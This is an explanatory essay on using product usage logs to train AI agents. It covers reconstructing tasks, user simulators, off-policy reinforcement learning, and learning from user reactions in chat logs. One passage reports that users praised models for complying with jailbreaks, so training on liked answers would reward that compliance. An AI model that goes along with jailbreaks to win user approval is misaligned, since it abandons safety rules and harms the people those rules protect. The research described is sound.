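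An AI agent then built a container with the original code. Projects often don't list all the tools they need, so Lu and colleagues searched the session's commands for programs the user already had installed. The container also had to work without internet access.

The grader was harder to recover, because 57.9% of the accepted changes in the public sessions didn't modify any test files. Another agent wrote new tests, which had to reject versions of the solution with one requirement deliberately broken. A model that hadn't seen the solution also attempted the task, and the test-writing agent corrected the tests if they wrongly passed or failed that attempt. Lu and colleagues checked 30 tasks whose tests this process had changed. On one model's attempts, the new tests wrongly rejected 34% of correct solutions, down from 68%, but accepted 24% of incorrect ones, up from 8%.

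Errors like these reduce what a model learns. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) compared training on two equally difficult sets of 512 tasks. Its researchers had checked only one set for tests that reject correct solutions. Training on that set produced scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro.

Few sessions are kept after filtering. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rejects sessions whose main result depends on private credentials, a live service or a deployment, as well as sessions with too little back-and-forth. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) starts from code changes that Meta employees made with an AI assistant and keeps only those that came from a single request.

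| Project | Starting material | Usable tasks | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, public code | 5,851 sessions | 242 | 4.1% |
| Lu and colleagues, one company's code | 375 sessions | 56 | 14.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | 11,260 sessions | 109 | 0.97% |
| Jha and colleagues | tens of thousands of code changes | 132 | under 1% |

These yields depend heavily on the filters. Wu and colleagues used the same 5,851 public sessions as Lu and colleagues, among other material, but got only 48 tasks from those sessions. The higher yield from one company's code suggests that access to private files helps, though 375 sessions from a single project is a small sample.

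Even a company that owns all its code can't always restore an earlier state of its systems. Jha and colleagues explain that some of Meta's tools expire after 30 days, and that the indexes its software relies on can expire within days. They therefore start from the current code and undo only the change the agent has to make. This stops working once later changes conflict with the one being undone, so they have to keep replacing tasks.

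Real websites pose a similar problem. *CUA-Gym* (2026) rules them out as training environments because they require logins, limit traffic and hold data that nobody can reset. The web agent in *MintAct* (2026) had access to recordings of real browsing that included all the web traffic, but its 10,000 reinforcement learning tasks used synthetic sites. A company that runs the website can log much more. *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (2026) rebuilds shopping sessions from records of every item on the shopper's screen, so an agent can choose a product that the shopper ignored.

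### Simulating users and software

Logs can also make simulated users more realistic. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared a model told to act like a person with the same model after fine-tuning on the user messages in WildChat, the public collection of chats. They trained a small assistant against each simulated user, with the same rewards and training method.

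In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant that had practised with the fine-tuned simulator to the original assistant 58% of the time. They preferred the assistant that had practised with the role-playing model to the original only 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Only the simulator differed between the two trained assistants, so this is unusually clean evidence that usage data can improve training.

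The benefit may not extend to agentic skill. The participants did writing tasks, and on a separate benchmark the two assistants did not differ significantly in math or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on math and coding problems depends mostly on the assistant's ability to solve them. Their simulated conversations also lasted at most five exchanges and involved no tools.

Wu and colleagues built simulated users for coding. For each recorded session, they gave a model the original user's goals and the situations where that user had stepped in. The simulator sends a message when the new agent reaches a similar situation. Human judges mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the simulator can't interrupt an agent partway through its work or edit files itself, as a real developer can.

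To train a simulated user, a developer needs complete conversations, including the assistant's replies. Logs rarely include the user's goal, so Suh and colleagues had a model infer it. Logs also don't show how the user would have reacted to a different answer. Even small collections can be useful. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which contains 909 real dialogues, reports that adding user profiles to a simulator raised its correlation with human judgements of assistants from 0.61 to 0.77.

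A developer could also train a model to imitate software, using logged commands and responses. The log would need the full responses and enough of the program's hidden state to explain them. For instance, if an agent searches a customer database, the answer depends on records that may not appear in the session. A learned simulator would have to invent any missing records, as Dong and colleagues warned.

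### Is a modest sample enough?

If logs serve mainly as a guide, most of their value may come from a fairly small sample. Suppose an agent fails in a million different ways, and the $r$-th most common kind of failure is $1/r$ as frequent as the most common one. If $p_r$ is the share of all failures that belong to kind $r$, then the kinds that appear in a random sample of $n$ failures account, on average, for this share of all failures:

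$$\sum_r p_r\left(1-(1-p_r)^n\right)$$

A sample of 10,000 failures reveals about 53% of the problem, compared with 69% for 100,000 and 85% for a million. The first 10,000 reveal more than the next 990,000. The distribution is only illustrative, and the later failures could matter more if they are expensive or occur mainly in long tasks.

A sample is much less adequate if the developer wants to turn each session into a task. Cursor never trains on the same prompt twice, so it needs a large supply of prompts. Lu and colleagues got tasks from 4.1% of the public sessions they used. At that rate, a developer would need about 24 million sessions to build a pool of a million tasks, which is about the size of Reflection's. Jha and colleagues say they got too few tasks for reinforcement learning, which typically needs thousands.

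A developer that knows which skills its model should practise can generate the tasks from material other than usage logs. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes 5,545 training tasks that agents at Xiaomi and several universities built from open-source code, without usage logs. Training on them improved Xiaomi's model on all five benchmarks, including DeepSWE, and adding more good tasks kept helping. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. The benefit of more usage data could therefore level off early, even while more practice tasks keep improving the model.

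A developer could test this by basing task mixes on random samples of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million sessions. It would generate the same number of tasks from each mix, train a copy of the same model on each set and test the copies on recent user requests. If scores stopped rising after 10,000 sessions, a sample of that size would be enough. If they kept rising, especially on long tasks, the developer with the most users would have an advantage. The developer could also train a copy on tasks that experts chose without seeing logs, to check whether it needed usage data at all. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

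### Keeping the sample up to date

Supporters of usage data can reply that even a good sample soon goes out of date, because tools change and people give agents new work. CursorBench's history supports this. The typical task more than doubled in size between the first version and the third. Version 3.0 covered editing, reorganising and debugging code, according to Cursor. Later versions added planning and code review, then long-horizon problems that include managing running jobs.

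Developers can do some of this renewal without users by matching new tasks to the model's current ability, as in *FrogNano* (2026). People's conversational habits may also change slowly. Suh and colleagues' simulator learned from chats from no later than May 2024, but the assistant trained with it still performed best against a second simulator based on chats with other assistants from a different period.

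New kinds of work are harder to anticipate without users, but a company may not need many users to keep up with them. Sampling 10,000 new sessions every month comes to 120,000 a year, which a company with a modest customer base could collect. Employees can provide some of these sessions, as Cursor's engineers do, although they are poor substitutes for accountants or lawyers. A company with customers in many professions would probably notice new uses first, and it would keep that advantage until rivals learned enough about those uses to build their own tasks.

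## Can a logged trace replace an environment that can be reset?

Rebuilding sessions as practice tasks takes a lot of work, and most sessions don't yield a usable task. Training directly on the logged traces, without an environment, would be much easier. The main obstacle is that a log shows only what followed the action the agent took, not what would have followed a different one.

Suppose the agent working on the date test rewrites the calendar code, and the user then tells it to check the time zone. A developer can tell from the log that the rewrite was a mistake, but not whether rereading the error message would have been enough or whether the agent should have asked a question first. In an environment that can be reset, the developer can return to that moment and try both.

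Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, put this limit into a formula. They trained an agent to operate graphical interfaces using stored demonstrations. If $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$, and $a_t^*$ and $S_{t+1}^*$ are the recorded action and the screen that followed it, the agent's next screen is

$$S_{t+1} = \begin{cases} S_{t+1}^* & \text{if } a_t \text{ matches } a_t^* \\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

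An agent can follow a recorded demonstration to the end only if it repeats every action. If it takes a different action, even a better one, the data contains no record of what would have happened next.

### Why one attempt isn't enough

Reinforcement learning often compares a model's attempts through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If the model makes $G$ attempts at a task and attempt $i$ scores $R_i$, GRPO calculates how much better or worse that attempt was than the rest of its group:

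$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

This number is the attempt's advantage. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts at the date test pass, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

The model learns only from groups that contain both a success and a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of such a group is

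$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For a task that the model solves 30% of the time, eight attempts have a 94% chance of producing a useful group. For a task it solves 3% of the time, the chance is 22% with eight attempts and 86% with 64. A single logged attempt never produces a useful group, because its score is also the group's mean.

A session may include a second attempt after the first one fails, but the two aren't comparable because the agent has already changed the project and the user has often explained what went wrong.

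### Correcting for an older model's behaviour

Most logs also come from a model that the developer has since updated. In theory, the developer can correct for this by giving each trace a weight, called an importance weight:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, h_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid x, h_t)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the model that produced the trace, $\pi_\theta$ is the model now in training, and $T$ is the number of steps. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to produce the whole trace, the trace counts double. With enough data, the weighted traces give a correct estimate of how well the new model would do, provided that the old model had some chance of taking any action the new one might take.

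Long traces can require an impossible amount of logged data. If the logarithms of the ratios at each step are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 0.1, an update typically makes a recorded action about a third more or less likely. Then $n$ logged traces of $T$ steps are worth only about $n e^{-0.1T}$ fresh ones. The effective sample shrinks by a factor of 1.6 for five-step traces and about 22,000 for 100-step traces. A million logged sessions of 100 steps would be worth about 45 fresh ones, because a few traces would receive nearly all the weight.

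The result depends heavily on how much the model has changed. With a variance of 0.01, 100 steps would shrink the sample by a factor of only 2.7. Real updates don't affect every step independently, so these figures are only a guide to how quickly the problem can grow as the number of steps increases.

Most training methods avoid the problem by using each trace for a few updates and then discarding it. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that this wastes data but is simple, and that a language model can produce new attempts with fairly little compute. While a trace is slightly out of date, GRPO usually corrects each token separately instead of multiplying all the ratios together. It also ignores many updates whose ratio falls outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Both steps keep the weights from becoming extreme, but they make the correction inexact.

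In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) used each batch of attempts for 1,024 updates instead of the usual four. With the normal limits on the ratio, one model's average score on five maths benchmarks was 41.8%, compared with 47.3% for standard training. With looser limits, the model learned quickly and then collapsed, because training kept adjusting the later parts of failed attempts even when the updated model had become very unlikely to get that far. Excluding such attempts raised the score to 48.0%.

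They also trained the model on a single batch of attempts, never refreshed. It scored 45.7% after the same number of updates, so old data can remain useful for much longer than the usual practice suggests. But these were maths problems that the model answered in a single turn, and the batch contained eight attempts at each. The researchers had also stored the probability of every token, which the correction requires. A developer can store these probabilities for its own product, but public logs lack them, so Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) had to use a biased approximation when they trained models on WildChat for *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*.

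Old data did more harm in other experiments. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16, although 80 to 95% of tokens still passed a test for being effectively on-policy. Even if each token independently had a 95% chance of passing, only 0.6% of 100-token passages would pass in full. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) reports that older data worsened results on coding and tool use, made little difference to summarising, and helped one of two algorithms on a travel-planning task.

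### Missing context, late outcomes and shared credit

The importance weight also requires the exact history that the agent saw. A log may omit hidden instructions or shorten a long conversation. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for example, kept only the last five messages when a chat had many turns. If an agent's decision depended on something the log leaves out, the developer will calculate the probability of that decision given a different history from the one the agent saw.

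Some outcomes appear long after the log ends. A new payment system might work until the end of the first month, then charge some customers twice. An AI developer that waits a month to score the session gets a more accurate score, but by then it may have replaced the model that did the work. In an environment, the grader can move the clock forward and run the month-end job immediately.

Even an accurate score doesn't show which actions produced it. This credit assignment problem gets worse as tasks get longer. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a useless detour in a successful trace gets as much credit as the decisive step. Over many attempts at the same task, useful actions appear more often in the successes and the detours roughly cancel out, but a single log records only one attempt.

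An environment allows a more direct test, because the developer can save the machine's state at step 40 and try several actions from there. *Android Coach* (2026) uses a related method to train a phone-operating agent. The agent proposes several actions at each state, and all of them are evaluated during training, so it learns more from a slow phone emulator.

### Stored traces against fresh attempts

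Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran one of the cleanest comparisons of offline and online training in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained a small model on pairs of its own answers, one better and one worse, using direct preference optimization (DPO). The model produced all its answers before training began in the offline version, and new ones after every update in the online version. They ran both versions on maths problems, and again on requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, where another model scored the answers.

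*Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison closer to agent work. The IBM team built 20 simulated services, such as a bank and a calendar, with 343 tools in total. A larger model used these services to generate most of the roughly 13,500 training examples. The team then trained four small models in two ways, by fine-tuning on the examples and by reinforcement learning on the same tasks in the live services.

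| Test | Before training | Stored traces | Fresh attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (Math500) | 47.4% | 53.7% | 58.7% | Lanchantin and colleagues |
| General requests (AlpacaEval) | 27.3% | 53.2% | 83.1% | Lanchantin and colleagues |
| Customer service with tools (τ²-bench), average of four models | 22.7% | 16.5% | 27.8% | Abdelaziz and colleagues |

In the first two rows, stored answers produced about half the gain that fresh ones did, even though they were unusually good for stored data. They came from the starting model itself and included several scored answers to each question. In the second row, the requests were usage data in both versions, so the difference in gain came from whether the model kept producing new answers to them.

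In the third row, copying stored traces made three of the four models worse. Fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning in one of the 12 comparisons by Abdelaziz and colleagues, 22.5% to 16.8%. Both methods used the same examples, but reinforcement learning used more computing because it also generated many new attempts. Poor traces may also explain part of the result. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on multi-turn conversations lowered scores on such conversations, and suggests that the quality of traces matters more than their number.

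The best counterexample is the research agent in *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained without any online reinforcement learning to answer hard questions by searching the web. It was fine-tuned on 33,000 traces from stronger models, then trained with DPO on 21,000 pairs of better and worse attempts. It scored 26.6% on a Chinese browsing benchmark, slightly ahead of WebSailor-32B, which is four times its size and was trained with online reinforcement learning.

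However, Zhou and colleagues still needed an environment and a grader to make the preference pairs, although not during the offline training itself. Their fine-tuned model attempted each task several times on the live web, and another model scored the attempts. Their results table also includes WebExplorer, another 8-billion-parameter agent, which scored 31.8% after online reinforcement learning. The larger WebSailor-v2 rose from 28.3% after fine-tuning to 44.1% after reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning did not improve a third agent, DeepDive.

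Cost was a major reason for avoiding live practice. Fifty training steps cost Zhou and colleagues about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. This is a serious obstacle for a university group, but the expense is trivial for a frontier developer.

Lu and colleagues found a way to get more from stored demonstrations. When their agent departs from the recorded action, the training program substitutes the recorded one and lets the agent continue. The agent therefore learns to work from its own earlier reasoning and actions instead of an expert's. Their starting model solved 14.9% of the 116 phone tasks in AndroidWorld. With the same data, ordinary offline reinforcement learning raised this to 15.7%, imitation to 21.7%, and the new method to 30.4%.

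That is a large gain without an environment, but the agent still earns credit only for matching the demonstration. If there are two good ways to book a table, training treats the unrecorded one as a mistake. *SOLAR-RL* (2026), which also simulates live feedback from stored traces, acknowledges that the coverage of the stored data limits what its agent can learn, and that the method "does not replace real interaction with a live environment".

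### Learning from the good parts of old traces

Stored traces can still be useful for supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't require comparing attempts. The strongest evidence comes from *ROSS* (2026), in which the AllSpark team reused attempts that a model had made during its own reinforcement learning. Developers normally throw these away. The team kept the attempts that had passed their tests, and a second model marked the useful parts of each. The model being trained read each whole trace but learned to reproduce only the marked parts. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.2% to 68.4%, and the team didn't need to generate any new attempts.

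Selecting which parts to train on improved the results. After reinforcement learning, the model averaged 42.1% on two programming benchmarks. Fine-tuning it on all its successful attempts in full lowered the average to 40.8%, while fine-tuning it on the selected parts raised the average to 44.2%. More reinforcement learning raised it only to 42.3%.

Old successes seem to make a model more reliable at things it can already do. The team examined 98 hard maths problems that earlier versions of a model had solved. The current version could still solve 97 of them within 32 attempts, but it succeeded on only 37.7% of single attempts. Greater reliability could help with long-horizon work, but old successes are less likely to give an agent an ability that none of its predecessors had.

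AllSpark's traces came from environments with graders, so the team knew which attempts had succeeded. Customer logs need another filter, such as the results of tests the agent ran during the session. Without one, fine-tuning on them can make a model worse. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a small model to copy the replies in a set of ChatGPT logs, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 81.9% to 73.2%. Some of those replies came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

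### Predicting what would have happened

A developer can replace the missing attempts with a prediction from a value function, a model that estimates how well an attempt will turn out from a given point onwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that older reinforcement learning methods train a value function alongside the agent, while GRPO saves computing by using the group's average instead. With a value function, the agent can learn something from a single log. If the function predicts a 30% chance of success for a session and the session succeeds, the result is 0.7 better than expected, and training can reinforce what the agent did.

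An agent can also use a value function to combine parts of different traces. One log might contain a good diagnosis of a bug followed by a bad repair, and another a poor diagnosis followed by a good repair. The agent could learn to follow the good diagnosis with the good repair, even though no log shows that whole sequence. This works only if both traces pass through situations that the value function treats as equivalent, which may rarely happen in long sessions on different customers' projects.

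The greater danger is that the function must estimate the value of actions that nobody tried. Some estimates will be too high, and training will push the agent towards those actions. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning (learning from a fixed set of past experience) therefore make their methods pessimistic. *SeqRoute* (2026) describes two such methods. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of actions that the data doesn't cover, and implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating them.

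*SeqRoute* applies such methods to production logs to decide which language model should handle each request without exceeding a budget. The methods suit that problem because there are only a few models to choose from, so the logs can cover each one. A coding agent, by contrast, can write almost any command, so logs can't cover them all. Pessimism keeps the agent close to what earlier agents did. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026), which uses offline reinforcement learning for maths, likewise notes that the best examples in the data generally limit the result. If no logged agent has ever finished building a payment system, the value function has no successful example to learn from.

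A value function trained on logs can also reflect correlations that aren't causal. Agents may ask fewer questions when a request is easy, in which case sessions without questions will succeed more often. If the value function's inputs don't include how easy each request was, training an agent with it may teach the agent to stop asking. In an environment that can be reset, the developer can run the same request with and without the question and compare the results.

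Outside language models, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) tested how useful old data is when the total number of steps in the environment is fixed. Implicit Q-learning on the record of 100,000 steps, with another 10,000 steps for checking the result, beat 110,000 steps of ordinary online learning in 8 of 12 simulated environments. Collecting new data for the offline stage instead won in only 4 of 12. Both approaches lost in the environments where online learning was already making fast, steady progress. Old data is therefore a useful supplement when live practice is scarce or slow, but a company that can run thousands of copies of a constructed software environment at once has neither problem.

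### Fresh logs and similar requests

Cursor's five-hour cycle keeps its usage data almost on-policy, which removes most of the need for importance weights. A slower cycle might also be enough, since Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing the model's maths answers every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update. On very long tasks, though, an agent might start with one version of the model and finish after the next one is released.

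Frequent updates don't provide a second attempt at the same request. A company with many users can partly make up for this, because many of them ask for similar things. This can work well for programming contests. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) trains code models on stored contest-style submissions whose results are already known, scoring each submission relative to the others. The developer then already has a group of attempts to compare, provided that the submissions answer the same problem and are run on the same tests.

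Customers' requests are rarely that similar. Suppose a developer groups sessions that all involve fixing a date bug, but half of the bugs are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. Almost two-thirds of the variation in scores (0.16 of a total variance of 0.25) comes from whether the bug was easy or hard. Training will reinforce whatever the agent happened to do on easy bugs. These errors average out over many sessions, which is probably one reason Cursor needs such large batches. They will average out much more slowly for payment systems, because sessions involving those systems are fewer and differ more from one another.

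A product could instead make two attempts at the same request, each in its own copy of the user's project, and record which one the user keeps. With a 30% success rate, 42% of these pairs would contain one success and one failure. With eight copies, 94% of the groups would contain at least one of each, the same as for GRPO. But a developer that copies the project and starts every attempt from the same point has built an environment that can be reset, in which the customer grades the attempts.

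## Do users' reactions teach a model what it did right? Results from chatbot logs

Users who choose between two attempts at a task are grading them, and users can be poor graders. Researchers have measured how much models learn from users' reactions, but mostly in chatbot conversations, because public logs of agents at work are few and small.

### The two public collections

Nearly all of this research uses WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with about a million conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and rank the answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* explains that people use the Arena mainly to test models, so its questions include more edge cases and badly defined tasks, while WildChat is closer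 to everyday use. Most of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are with Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023.

Developers replaced all these models long ago, and researchers outside the companies can't get comparable logs for newer ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that few open collections of logs exist because nobody had a good way to learn from them. Companies also have reasons to keep their logs private, since users expect confidentiality and rivals could train on anything published. Researchers therefore usually train a newer model on conversations that an older one had, which makes the data off-policy.

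### How often people react

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, 26.5% retried a request with feedback, 5% retried one without feedback, and 1.25% expressed satisfaction. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorted 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection and found that 17% were negative, 1% were positive and 82% gave no clear opinion.

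Excluding opening messages, 36% of the messages in the first study contain requests for improvement, about twice the 17% in the second. The rates probably differ because Jin and colleagues count merely adding detail to a request as feedback. Both studies found very little praise. A satisfied user usually asks for something else or leaves, so the logs contain far more evidence of what a model did wrong than of what it did right.

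Feedback is concentrated in long conversations. Jin and colleagues classed 83% of user messages after the fifth turn as attempts to improve an earlier answer. People who get a good first answer have less reason to keep talking, so a developer that trains on long conversations will see a disproportionate number of failures.

Automatic sorting also makes mistakes. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with human labels for every user turn in 108 conversations. The model found only 36% of the turns that contained feedback, and 39% of the turns it flagged contained none. A stronger model would do better, but training data selected this way contains many errors.

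### Praise for the wrong things

Liu, Zhang and Choi found many jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, among the rare positive reactions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Users praised the model for complying and encouraged it to go further. A developer that rewards every answer users liked would also reward the model for complying with jailbreaks. In WildChat, by contrast, the requests that led to praise were of higher quality than average, perhaps because users were pleased to get good answers to difficult, specific questions.

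Users also complain when a model correctly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues used users' reactions to train a reward model, which predicts how satisfied a user will be with an answer. Among roughly 186,000 examples, they found 572 complaints about justified refusals, just 0.3% of the data, and corrected the labels. On a test where refusing was right, the reward model trained with these corrections scored the refusal higher 90% of the time, compared with 28.5% for a version trained without them.

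The corrections lowered the reward model's accuracy on harmless requests, where helping was right, from 97% to 72%. A few hundred labels evidently changed how it scored refusals in general, not only refusals of harmful requests.

### What happens when a model trains on complaints

Liu, Zhang and Choi also tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. They used GPT-4o-mini to write better answers to logged requests, then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of these answers. In plain distillation, GPT-4o-mini answered random requests from the logs. In the complaint-informed version, they gave it an answer that a user had complained about, along with the complaint, and had it rewrite the answer to address the complaint. They then trained the small model to give the rewritten answer as its first reply to the original request.

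Both versions teach the small model to imitate a stronger one, so the effect of complaints is best measured by comparing the two versions with each other rather than with the untrained model. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions that people wrote for testing, and on 500 longer, more complex user requests from WildBench.

| Model and logs | MT-Bench, plain distillation | MT-Bench, complaint-informed | WildBench, plain distillation | WildBench, complaint-informed |
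|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.37 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.19 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 6.02 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.96 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 31.8 |

Using complaints in training helped in three of four settings on MT-Bench but hurt in all four on WildBench. Vicuna's WildBench score ended up below the 26.0 it had before this training. Mistral had started at −19.0, so it still improved a lot, but less than it would have without the complaints.

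A third version helps explain the largest fall. GPT-4o-mini answered the requests that had drawn complaints, but without seeing the complaints. Mistral trained on these WildChat answers scored 51.7. Choosing requests that had gone badly therefore lowered the score by about 4.5 points, and using the complaints to write the answers lowered it by another 20.

One explanation is that complaints often reveal a wish that the original request didn't mention. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model that learns to answer the first message with a vegan recipe will also give vegan recipes to people who don't want them. WildBench requests tend to be clear and complete, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less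 closely. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to remove complaints that reflected only one user's taste, it kept 48% of all the complaints.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method based on this distinction. The model first splits a user's message into separate points. It learns a point as default behaviour if every fully valid answer to the original request would have to satisfy it, as with a factual correction. If only some valid answers would satisfy the point, as with a request for an analogy from cooking, a second component learns when to suggest it. The method does not train on new requests or unclear remarks.

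### Did the judge miss the improvement?

Liu, Zhang and Choi also compared the rewritten answers directly in the same study. A reward model scored the answer informed by the user's complaint higher than one written from scratch only 48% of the time, even when its input included the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think results like this reflect poor judging rather than useless feedback.

To test this, they planted errors in strong answers to 500 difficult questions. For example, a database command meant to delete inactive users would lose its condition and delete all users. A model then tried to improve each answer, with or without a simulated complaint explaining the fix. The larger of two models repaired 86% of the errors without the complaint and 96% with it, while the smaller one repaired 43% and 78%. In a smaller test, telling the larger model only that something was wrong raised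 its success rate by about 3 percentage points, so the detail in a complaint matters a lot.

Real complaints from public chat logs gave a similar result. The larger model resolved the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and 89% after seeing it, compared with 26% and 53% for the smaller model. But when the larger model resolved the problem only after seeing the complaint, a strong AI judge preferred that answer just 34% of the time. The judge seems to have missed errors that the model also missed, and to have been influenced by changes in style.

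This is good evidence that complaints contain information, but the results for real complaints are less certain because another AI judge decided whether each problem had been resolved, and it agreed only weakly with a human checker on these. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train any model on the improved answers. Their criticism applies most directly to comparisons between rewrites and may not explain the fall on WildBench, which used new requests.

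The larger of the two models found most of the problems by itself, which suggests that an even stronger model would learn nothing new from many complaints. The remaining complaints could be especially valuable, because neither the model nor an AI judge would detect those problems without the user. These complaints are a good reason to collect usage data, but a frontier developer has to find them among all the others.

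### Learning from the next message

Kleine Buening and colleagues found a way to use a user's next message without writing a new answer. Their method compares how likely the model considers each token of an answer before and after it sees that message. Given the conversation and the earlier part of the answer, let $p_i$ be the probability of the $i$-th token before the model sees the user's message, and $q_i$ its probability afterwards. The token's advantage is

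$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer and gets a full sentence. The user objects, and given that objection, the model assigns lower probabilities to the words after "yes". If a token's probability falls from 20% to 5%, its advantage is about −1.4, and training makes the model less likely to produce it next time. If the user's next message is about something unrelated, the probabilities barely change, so the message has little effect on training. The method needs no separate grader, but it depends on the model understanding the complaint.

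Researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, taken from a subset that other researchers had selected because it contained feedback. The clearest gain was on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers to general requests.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Hard maths and coding prompts (ArenaHard) | Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
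| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, fine-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B became much better at producing answers the judge preferred and slightly worse at difficult problems. The larger Qwen3-8B improved a little on everything. Training it on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead of selected ones raised its AlpacaEval score only to 50.7 and lowered its score on hard prompts from 14.0 to 13.4.

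Training on old logs with this method still works better than imitating them, so the users' objections were more useful than the answers they objected to. Training Qwen3-4B to copy the logged answers lowered its instruction-following score and halved its AlpacaEval score to 18.9.

In a separate test, a simulated user preferred short, casual explanations. After the model was trained on 50 exchanges with this user, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. A developer can evidently teach a model one person's taste with little data.

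### Turning reactions into rewards

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested two uses of WildChat on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the first, the model rewrote answers that users had criticised and was then trained to prefer the rewrites. In the second, a reward model chose among 64 new answers to each request, using a summary of what that user had liked before. Each had a control that used the same general training method without the feedback or the summary.

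| Training | AlpacaEval | Win rate against ChatGPT's logged answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 32.5% |
| Rewrites without feedback | 34.7% | 46.3% |
| Rewrites with feedback | 35.2% | 52.0% |
| Rewards without user summaries | 77.0% | 47.9% |
| Rewards with user summaries | 77.9% | 51.3% |

The controls show that users' reactions mainly taught the model about people's preferences. On AlpacaEval, which isn't tailored to particular users, almost all of the gain came from the training method and less than one point came from knowledge of the users. That knowledge added three to six points in the last column, where an AI judge considered what individual WildChat users wanted.

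Jin and colleagues found that training on the rewrites improved the model by roughly 20 points when they removed bad rewrites first, but by only about three when they didn't. They also found that conversations from 1,268 users produced a better model than the same quantity from 10 users. Peng and colleagues similarly got better reward models from a fixed amount of data when it came from ten times as many people. Variety among users seems to help, but even a small company can have 1,268 users.

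Peng and colleagues then trained another 8-billion-parameter Llama model by using their reward model to score its new attempts. This is a promising use of logs because the model can attempt each request as many times as the developer wants. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when the scores came from ArmoRM, an existing reward model trained on pairs of better and worse answers. It gained most on two tests of general requests, about eight points on each. It gained two points on difficult maths and one on knowledge questions. When it learned from a fixed set of its own earlier attempts instead of new ones, its average reached only 58.6.

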